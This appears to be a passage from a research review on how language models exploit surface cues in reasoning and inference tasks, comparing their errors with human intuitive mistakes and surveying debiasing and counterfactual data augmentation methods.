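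Hi-ToM is an awkward choice for the second test because a model could do well on it by using a different shortcut. A high score would therefore not have shown that the model could reason about beliefs, though the fall in accuracy does show that what it learned from ExploreToM did not transfer.

The bottom row gives the cleanest comparison in these studies of training with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the same model, used the same training data and rewarded right answers, but the run with reasoning scored 10.4 points higher. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was almost 23 points. "No shortcuts" here means that no proposed rule beat guessing by 20 points or more and that simple features predicted the answers only weakly, so some weaker shortcuts may remain. Still, reasoning helped a lot when the audit found no shortcuts and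 didn't help when a shortcut could solve the task. What a reasoning model learns seems to depend on whether its training problems can be solved from surface cues, much as it did for BERT on MNLI.

### Why convincing working is weak evidence

A model generates its chain of thought by the same process as its answer. If it is already more likely to give one answer, it may produce steps that lead to that answer, so the steps may not be an accurate record of how it got there.

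Zhong and colleagues describe a model, trained on data with shortcuts, that was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are. The model listed the moves one by one, worked out from Jack's movements that he would expect the beans to be in a red envelope, and then wrote "Therefore" and gave this as the answer to the whole question. Its working left out what Emma knew about Jack and what Nathan knew about Emma. Because each sentence reads like reasoning, someone checking it quickly might not notice the missing steps. Zhong and colleagues report that models trained on such data answered more than 90% of the questions in that dataset correctly, but gave logically sound working only about one time in ten.

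The share of sound reasoning steps didn't explain why some models were more accurate than others in one study. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 chains of thought from five open-weight models into sentences and had GPT-4o label each one. For every model, between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound, yet accuracy on the altered puzzles ranged from 22% to 50%. One wrong assumption near the start can lead to a wrong answer even if most of the later steps are valid. The sample was small and GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, so the analysis may also have missed differences between the models.

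Checking for a particular thought is difficult too. Li, Krishnan and Padman counted a reply as mentioning the hidden constraint if it shared at least two content words with a description of that constraint. If the description was that the car must be at the car wash, the reply "The car wash is so close that you can leave the car at home" would count, even though it contradicts the constraint.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead a model that reads it. Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to their probability problems, in three forms. A wrong number alone reduced accuracy by 11% relative to its earlier level, and a wrong number with a fallacious argument they had written reduced it by 7%. The third form was a wrong answer and explanation produced by the best-performing model that had failed on that problem. This reduced accuracy by 34%, and models with chain of thought were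 not clearly better protected than those without.

A user's suggestion is a surface cue, and here it was most effective when it came with a chain of reasoning from another model. A model's own reasoning could strengthen a cue in the same way. If an early step follows a misleading cue, it may produce a plausible argument for the wrong answer, and the model may build on that argument instead of checking it. None of these experiments tested this directly. Researchers could do so by inserting a wrong first step into a model's reasoning and measuring how often the model recovers, with a correct step of the same length as a control.

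## Do people make the same errors?

People also take shortcuts when they answer questions. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, described one kind as attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one instead, usually without noticing. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

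x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. If the bat instead costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. The two versions form a minimal pair, and someone who answers 10 cents to both shows overstability. The Moses illusion also shows overstability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although in the story Noah took them.

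Students' errors in school arithmetic more closely resemble the errors models make on word problems. Lewis and Mayer (1987) found that students more often chose the wrong operation when a word such as "more" suggested it. Suppose Ann has 8 marbles, which is 3 more than Ben has. Ben has 5, but a student who adds because of the word "more" will say 11. Similarly, some models treated "discount" as a signal to multiply.

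Around 1980, French researchers told young pupils that a ship was carrying some sheep and goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils gave a number, often by adding the animals together. The models that subtracted the five small kiwis from Oliver's total did something similar. But the pupils may have assumed that a teacher wouldn't set a problem without an answer, so their replies don't prove they misread the question.

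### Intuitive errors in successive GPT models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compared people and models directly. They gave 150 new problems modelled on the CRT to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They called a wrong answer "intuitive" if it was the one the problem invites. These are some of the results, in percent:

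| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, until they were more common than in people, and then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The smaller models made fewer of them mostly because they failed in other ways, since a model has to follow a problem fairly well before it can make the same mistake as a person.

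Even the smaller models' correct answers may have come from a surface heuristic. Nearly all of those answers were to problems like this one from the original CRT: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? People tend to say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. The small models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the prompt, which here is also 5.

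ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but this doesn't fully explain its success. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%.

The team also wrote 50 questions like the one about Moses. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. The team counted "Gaudí" as an intuitive error only if the model gave the right city when asked separately, so ignorance doesn't explain these errors. GPT-3 (davinci-003) made them on 72% of the questions. People made them on 64%, according to an earlier version of the study, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

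### Does a hint repair the error?

Someone who says 10 cents can often correct the answer when asked to check it. Hagendorff and colleagues tried two hints on GPT-3 (davinci-003), with these results in percent:

| Task | Hint | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT problems | None | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| CRT problems | "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" | 28 | 29 | 43 |
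| Questions with a false assumption | None | 18 | 72 | 10 |
| Questions with a false assumption | "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" | 54 | 28 | 18 |

The algebra hint cut intuitive errors by 51 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 23. The model often set up the algebra badly or made a mistake solving it, so the tempting answer was not the only obstacle. The other hint worked better, perhaps because the model had already learned the relevant facts and the hint indicated what kind of problem to look for. Only the model received these hints, so the results don't show whether people's errors would change in the same way.

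Solved examples helped more. With seven examples, the model's accuracy rose from 12% to 92% on problems about something that doubles every day. In one such problem, lily pads cover a lake in 48 days, and the question is when they covered half of it. The answer is always one day before the end. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the improvement as better intuition, but the model could have learned to subtract one from the number of days, which would fail if the lilies tripled each day or the question asked about a quarter of the lake. An improvement on one type of problem may therefore mean that a model has replaced one surface heuristic with another.

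In *CODE OWNS THE SIMULATION, JEV OWNS THE EVALUATION*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each listed option without writing any reasoning. On the same 150 CRT problems, now with four options each, Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time. They also wrote a control version of each problem in which the intuitive answer was right. Jev answered 96% of these correctly, so it was not just avoiding tempting answers.

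A list of options makes the problems easier, since a model only has to check whether 5 cents fits the stated prices. The problems and their solutions had also been public for several years. But Jev did follow surface cues on other tasks. In a text game set in a house, it had to put a clean butterknife in a drawer. When it held an unwashed one, it favoured going straight to the drawer, which the instruction mentions, over going to the sink. Jev was 99% accurate at steps where the right command mentioned something from the instruction, but 36% accurate at steps where such commands were wrong.

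In simple two-player games where the option with the best average payoff was the wrong choice, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time. Telling it to rule out moves the opponent would never make raised this only to 37% or 38%, while telling it the opponent's move raised it to 98%. When asked separately, Jev could usually predict that move. Its errors in these games therefore resemble those of a person who knows that Noah built the ark but doesn't use that fact when asked how many animals Moses took aboard.

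### When the conclusion is believable

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but many people accept it. Far fewer accept the same argument when "write essays" becomes "are professors", a difference psychologists call a content effect.

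Believability can produce the same two errors, although, like the familiarity of a hypothesis in NLI, it isn't strictly a surface cue. Someone who accepts the argument about essays but rejects the one about professors is giving different answers to arguments with the same logic.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems for three tasks and gave them to people and to models that included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. In the simplest task, they asked, for example, what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models both did well, and neither was significantly more accurate when the right conclusion was believable. On arguments like the one about students, believability affected people and all the models. The effect was usually stronger when the conclusion was believable, because people and models then tended to call the argument valid whether or not it was.

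The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The goal is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. These are D, which might not have a 3 behind it, and 7, which might have a D behind it. Many people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule names, even though nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. People do much better when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21.

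Realistic rules helped both people and models in Lampinen and colleagues' study too, though the gain was only marginally significant for two of the five models. But people and models made different errors. People more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose an irrelevant card, like the F. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers scored the models, because the models' errors sometimes looked more human without one correction.

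More recent models may do better than people on the Wason task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tested in English, Hebrew and Russian, beat a human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. But the task is famous, so the models may have learned the answer from their training text.

### People on HANS

McCoy and colleagues also tested 95 crowdworkers on part of HANS. The workers' average accuracy was 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same kind of workers on MNLI. From the totals alone, it might seem that the overlap heuristic misleads people as it did BERT.

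The breakdown by correct answer shows otherwise. The crowdworkers got 75% of the valid pairs right and 77% of the others, whereas BERT had answered "entails" to almost everything. Suppose that a share h of people's answers came from the overlap heuristic and the rest had an accuracy of a on both kinds of pair. Their accuracy would be:

valid pairs: h + (1 − h)a

other pairs: (1 − h)a

If people took a share h of their answers from the heuristic, their accuracy would be h higher on the valid pairs than on the others. Even a 20% share would have put them 20 points higher on the valid pairs, but they scored two points lower. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these heuristics are unlikely to explain people's errors. Carelessness or difficult sentences would fit the figures better.

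People do sometimes accept a fragment of a sentence as true. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. The overall averages could hide a few constructions that mislead people in this way.

### Models that play the part of people

The most recent comparison, *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026), examined whether participants simulated by language models could replace real ones in psychology research. The researchers gave 473 British and American adults two short tests in the style of the CRT. One was CRT2, a published test that asks, for example, how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. There is none, but many people say 27 cubic feet. The other was a new four-item test.

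Each model took the tests as 471 different characters. The prompt gave a character's age and other personal details, personality traits, and level of reflection from 0 to 4. These are the percentages of answers that were intuitive errors:

| Who answered | New test | CRT2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13.1 | 10.3 |
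| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The human figure for CRT2 is an estimate of how people would have done if none had seen the items before. The unadjusted figure is 22.8%, and 41% to 75% of people had already seen any given item. Well-known items can therefore distort people's scores as well as models'.

Claude Sonnet 5 matched people exactly on CRT2, but its errors were distributed differently. About half of its characters got full marks, so the other half made all the errors. For the three models that made errors, a character's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 for people. The models seem to have portrayed each character as either good or bad at such puzzles.

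The effect of thinking supports this interpretation. In a smaller run with 150 characters, Claude Sonnet 5 made intuitive errors in 17.3% of its answers with thinking on and 2.3% with it off. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 12.7% and 1.1%. If the errors came from answering too quickly, turning thinking off should have made them more common. The models may instead have used their thinking to work out what an unreflective person would say, though Weatherhead and colleagues didn't test this.

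Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave intuitive wrong answers 10.2% of the time once it was told that these counted as good role-play. The gap between 41.1% and 25.5% therefore measures how closely a model imitated people. It does not show how often the model would make these mistakes outside a role, because every run used a character.

### What does a matching error show?

A model and a person can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. On a CRT problem, a person might say 10 cents because they rushed, an older GPT model might say it because it is a likely continuation of the text, and Claude Sonnet 5 might say it to stay in character. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the older models' errors could only have come from something like fast human thinking, because those models couldn't deliberate without writing. This argument rules out deliberation, but it doesn't show that the remaining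 process resembles human intuition, and Hagendorff and colleagues say they don't equate the two.

The training text may also have contained the human errors. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for content effects. A model might copy the bad inferences people have written down, or it might learn to favour believable conclusions because most of the sentences it has to predict are believable. People could acquire the same tendency either way. Telling the two explanations apart would require training models on altered text.

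Differences in performance between people and models can also mislead. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* that they need not reflect differences in ability, because people and machines often face different constraints. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its working in 97% of its answers, while only one person did, according to the earlier version of the study. In the Wason task, people clicked on cards and could change their minds, while models had to name both cards in one reply.

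People who took longer over the Wason task were more accurate, but offering a bonus made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, beat chance with realistic rules, although people as a whole didn't do significantly better than chance. A model may therefore look better when compared with people who answer quickly than with people who take their time.

Comparing individual items gives better evidence than comparing total scores. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models tended to fail on the same items in the two simpler tasks, even among items with the same kind of content. Models were more confident on the items that people answered faster. Claude Sonnet 5 made the most intuitive errors on the same items as people did, and the fewest on the same items too. This was also true on the new test, for which no human results were public when the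 model was trained.

In other studies, the match was much weaker. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the models' wrong answers on classic tests of bias were not the typical human errors. GPT-3.5 gave the typical error most often, but only in 21.7% of cases. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments, many of which had no correct answer. It measured the match by R², the share of the variation in people's average responses that a model's responses predicted. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments, whereas one half of the human participants predicted the other half with an R² of 0.93. These experiments covered common-sense judgements in general, so they don't show how closely models match people in the errors that surface cues cause.

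### Is this just what fast judgement looks like?

Shared errors are a good reason not to treat reliance on a cue as proof that a model lacks an ability. Most people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can subtract, and people who say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark often know that it was Noah. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content in both people and models. This fits the finding that models often miss a constraint but can use it once a prompt states it.

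But people don't seem to make all of the cue-based errors that models make. The crowdworkers showed no sign of the bias that dominated BERT's answers on HANS, and the human raters of CORE-100 were clearly more selective than six of the ten models. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the household game, but few people would be likely to put a dirty knife away when asked for a clean one.

Errors that people don't share are also more informative about a model's training. When a model and a person both give the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, the model's error could come from the human text it was trained on, the difficulty of the problem, or a sensible rule applied too widely. BERT's errors on HANS are easier to trace to its training, because people didn't make them in the same pattern and adding HANS-like examples to the training data removed most of them.

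## Can training remove reliance on known cues?

If a model relies on a cue because the cue predicted the answers in its training data, different training should weaken that reliance. Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples with small edits that change the correct label, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Debiasing changes the training objective or the weight of each example. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from classifiers far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

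### Editing examples so that the cue stops working

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entailed the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", and the label became "contradicts".

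The hypothesis is the same in both versions. General words like "tool" are typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, but here "tool" appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the premise can't get both pairs right.

Workers edited each premise twice and each hypothesis twice, to produce both of the other labels each time. *PairCFR* (2024) counts 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones in the full dataset. About 8,300 of these were for training. These are BERT's results, in percent:

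| Training data | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, four fifths of them edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on edited pairs instead of the same number of ordinary pairs raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about four. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs still scored ten points lower on edited premises than BERT trained on the edited data, though it scored higher on edited hypotheses.

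Kaushik and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They report that its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 69% to 44% when it was trained on the edited data, but the 69% came from training on 500,000 pairs. When trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, it scored 60%, so the edits account for about 16 points of the fall. Some clues remained in the edited data, because 44% is still above the 35% that the classifier would score by always giving the most common label.

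The method also worked on film reviews. When workers turned a negative review into a positive one, they had no reason to change the film's genre, so words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the label. BERT scored 95.1% on edited reviews after training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, compared with 86.1% after training on 3,400 ordinary ones. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 1.7 points lower after training on the mixed set.

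A model could do well on edited reviews by learning the workers' editing habits, since the same process produced the training and test edits. The edits did leave detectable traces, as a BERT classifier could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But the model trained with edits also did four or five points better on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which the workers had edited. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from better use of the text.

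### Edits can strengthen other cues

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa-base on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text instead of photo captions. The model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.

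One likely reason is that a small edit repeats most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues point out that if editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

When the phrase "and false is not true" followed each MNLI hypothesis, a model trained on the edited data did worse than one trained on the ordinary pairs or on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' word counts support this, since "no" was among the ten words workers added most often when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Editing a premise makes the hypothesis's wording less predictive of the label, but workers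 editing a hypothesis can repeat the habits that made it predictive in the first place.

Training on the edited data didn't stop models from relying on word overlap either. Huang and colleagues also tested examples like those in HANS, but accuracy stayed below 3%, so they left out the detailed results.

Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), attribute such mixed results to the narrow range of features that people edit. Any feature an editor leaves unchanged appears equally often with both labels, even if it matters. For example, a worker might edit the review "The acting was terrible and I kept checking my watch" by changing only "terrible" to "wonderful". Checking one's watch is usually a bad sign, but here it appears in both the negative and the positive review, so a model may learn to ignore it. Joshi and He also argue that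 edits can worsen spurious correlations already in the data, as seems to have happened with "no".

If narrow edits are the problem, looser edits should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews. Training on the edited reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

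### Adding exceptions to the overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues knew which cue they wanted to remove, so they could add training examples in which that cue gave the wrong answer. They added 30,000 sentence pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, none of them in the test set. BERT then got essentially every HANS pair right, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.1% to 84.4%). DA, which has no information about word order, still failed where word order mattered, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

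BERT could have memorised the 30 templates, so McCoy and colleagues retrained it five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested it on those. For six constructions, they left out both the valid pairs and the invalid ones in the same run. The table compares BERT trained only on MNLI ("before") with BERT trained on the remaining templates as well ("after"), in percent:

| Construction left out | Valid pairs accepted: before | After | Invalid pairs rejected: before | After |
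|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Relative clauses, such as "who the tourists saw" | 99 | 100 | 18 | 84 |
| Adverbs, such as "certainly" and "probably" | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clauses after "remembered that" or "said that" | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
| Clauses after words such as "because" or "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Main clauses that accompany such a clause | 100 | 97 | 0 | 17 |

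The first three rows show that BERT learned something from the other templates that helped it separate valid from invalid pairs in constructions it hadn't been trained on.

In the fifth row, the extra training made BERT worse at telling valid pairs from invalid ones. Before the training, it accepted 100% of the valid pairs and 50% of the invalid ones. Afterwards it rejected nearly everything, accepting only 3% of the valid pairs and none of the invalid ones. If the test had included only invalid pairs, this row would have looked like the greatest success.

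With passives, BERT's answers depended on which kind it had seen in training, not on who did what to whom. In one run, the training set included valid passives but no invalid ones, and BERT accepted every invalid passive in the test. In another, it included only invalid passives, and BERT rejected every valid one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, so examples meant to remove one surface heuristic had apparently taught it another.

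McCoy and colleagues also used an outside test of comparisons, a construction that HANS doesn't contain. In one pair, the premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the animals. BERT's accuracy on the invalid pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still accepted all the valid pairs, so the improvement wasn't just the result of rejecting more pairs overall. They think accuracy improved more on short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

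### Giving the exceptions more weight

Debiasing can use the examples already in the training set. In a method called product of experts, researchers first train a limited model that sees only the cue, for example the hypothesis or the amount of word overlap. They then train the main model in combination with it:

p(label) ∝ p_model(label) × p_bias(label)

Here p_model comes from the main model and p_bias from the cue-only model, and the products are rescaled to add up to one. The loss depends on the combined probability, but training adjusts only the main model. After training, the researchers use the main model alone.

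Suppose there are two labels, and the cue-only model gives "entails" a probability of 0.9 for a pair with full word overlap. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives 0.5. The combined probability of "entails" is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.11, if "entails" is correct and −ln(0.1), or 2.30, if it is wrong. Without the cue-only model, the loss would be 0.69 either way.

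The effect on training depends on how hard each example pushes the main model's log-odds. That push equals one minus the combined probability of the correct label. Take 100 such pairs, of which the cue gets 90 right:

| Training | Push towards "entails" | Push away from "entails" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Product of experts | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |

Ordinary training pushes the main model towards the overlap rule. In the product of experts, the push from the pairs that follow the rule and the opposite push from the ten exceptions cancel out, so learning the rule doesn't reduce the loss. The main model can reduce the loss further only by learning something that separates the exceptions from the other pairs, such as who did what to whom.

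This balance requires the cue-only model to be about as confident as it is accurate. If it gave "entails" a probability of 99% but was right only 90% of the time, the main model would compensate by giving "entails" a probability of only about 8% whenever the words overlapped. The main model would then be using the opposite heuristic, which would do very well on the HANS exceptions.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

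A cue that is right 90% of the time helps on ordinary test questions, so a model that stops using it tends to lose accuracy there. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found this with earlier debiasing methods and proposed a remedy called confidence regularization. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way. They then soften its probabilities on examples that the cue alone could solve, and train a second model to match the softened values:

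target(label) ∝ p_teacher(label)^(1 − β)

Here β is the probability that the cue-only model gives to the correct label. Suppose the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.99. If the cue points to the correct label and β is 0.9, the target probability for that label falls to about 0.61. If the cue points to a wrong label and β is 0.1, the target stays at about 0.98. The second model therefore learns to make less confident predictions when the cue alone would give the correct answer, though the target still favours the correct label. Utama and colleagues report a gain of about seven points on HANS with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

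Debiasing doesn't always improve accuracy on new kinds of text. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for BERT models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Product of experts, aimed at clues in the hypothesis, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on one half of MNLI and 0.5 on the other. A related method, which gives less weight to examples a model can solve from those clues, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the first half and left it unchanged on the second.

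### Finding the cue automatically

Product of experts and confidence regularization require someone to identify the cue beforehand. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) avoids this by training a model briefly on a small part of the data. Such a model tends to learn the easiest patterns first, so its confident answers can be used in place of those of a cue-only model. Other methods train an ordinary model and then give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong.

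These methods can go wrong because they assume that easy patterns are bad and hard examples are useful. The word "amazing" is an easy but legitimate sign of a positive review, and a hard example may just be mislabeled. When Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 SNLI examples that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had misclassified, one of the researchers disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. Adding such examples to the training set did not improve accuracy on harder tests.

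A model can also still detect a cue after its behaviour improves. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained probes to detect known cues in models' activations. The more strongly a method pushed a model away from a cue, the more easily the probes could extract that cue. This makes sense if a model has to detect high overlap to avoid relying on it. The gains on challenge sets are still real, but the finding suggests that these methods change how a model uses a cue without removing its ability to detect it.

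### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to edit dataset examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predicted a label. "Nobody is", for example, appeared 1,784 times, always in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote premises to change the label while leaving the hypothesis, and therefore the phrase, unchanged. Román Jaimes kept only the rewrites that passed checks by both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

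This produced 14,631 edited pairs to go with the same number of originals. The model was ELECTRA-Small, which has about 14 million parameters and had already learned from all of SNLI. "Both versions right" is the share of 468 original and edited test pairs for which the model labelled both versions correctly:

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
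| Originals and their edited versions | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an equal number of random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Training only on the selected pairs made the model worse at ordinary ones. Mixing in random SNLI pairs, newly sampled for each epoch, prevented most of that loss without reducing the gain.

The gain of 17.5 points is harder to interpret, because the same pipeline wrote the training and test edits. GPT-5-mini's edits may contain recognisable patterns, just as the crowd workers' writing did. The pipeline also never produced an edited pair with the label "leaves open", so a model that learned to recognise rewritten premises could rule out one of the three labels. Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS or on edits written by people, either of which would help show whether the gain depends on such cues.

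Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, used a more elaborate method that doesn't require a named cue. Several classifiers vote on which words determine a text's label. A language model breaks the text into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object, and changes those that contain the chosen words. It leaves alone statements with words that only some of the classifiers relied on, since these are more likely to be spurious, and then writes a new text from the result. Here is BERT's accuracy on ordinary tests, in percent. AugGPT, the comparison method, also uses a language model to write new examples but doesn't target spurious correlations:

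| Added data | SST-2 (reviews) | IMDb (reviews) | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| AugGPT | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| CoBA | 94.9 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

AugGPT achieved most or all of the same improvement, except on IMDb. Much of CoBA's gain therefore probably comes from more varied text written by a stronger model, and less of it from removing cues.

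Jin and colleagues also tested BERT-base on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. CoBA raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.8% on SNLI and from 52.3% to 87.2% on film reviews. The starting accuracy on film reviews is suspiciously low. In the original study, BERT scored 82.2% on edited reviews after training on just 1,700 ordinary ones, and 88.3% after training on 19,000. Jin and colleagues' SNLI figures fit the earlier results much better, so the 5.6-point gain on SNLI is more believable.

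### Do the results carry over to large models?

Companies that sell access to closed models may let customers fine-tune them, but customers choose only the examples and can't change the loss. This rules out product of experts. Stacey and colleagues therefore looked for better training examples, with a limit of 10,000 per model. They first measured what ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI did. The harder tests were six NLI test sets, including three rounds of questions that people had written to fool models:

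| Model | Fine-tuned? | SNLI | Harder tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning made both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini better at SNLI and worse at the harder tests. The models may have learned SNLI's surface cues, but they could also have learned its conventions, such as treating both sentences as descriptions of one photo. Stacey and colleagues counted a test as harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which exaggerates that model's drop a little. This selection doesn't exaggerate Gemini's drop, which was larger.

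They then replaced up to 500 of the examples for each label. Choosing examples for which GPT-4o-mini's predictions were least certain raised its score on the harder tests by 1.5 points, a gain that became statistically significant only after 20 training runs. For Gemini, whose probabilities weren't available, they used long, complex examples that Gemini had generated, which raised its score by 2.8 points. The same approach raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 1.3 points but lowered that of a third model, Command R, by 1.2. At best, careful selection recovered a little over a quarter of the points lost in fine-tuning.

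Small classifiers are a poor guide to the size of these effects. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, scored 93.1% on SNLI, slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but its 48.4% on the harder tests was 11 points below GPT-4o-mini's score. Stacey and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are no longer suitable baselines for studying robustness. Some of the old problems have also gone away without special training. GPT-4 got all the lexical overlap exceptions in HANS right with a plain prompt.

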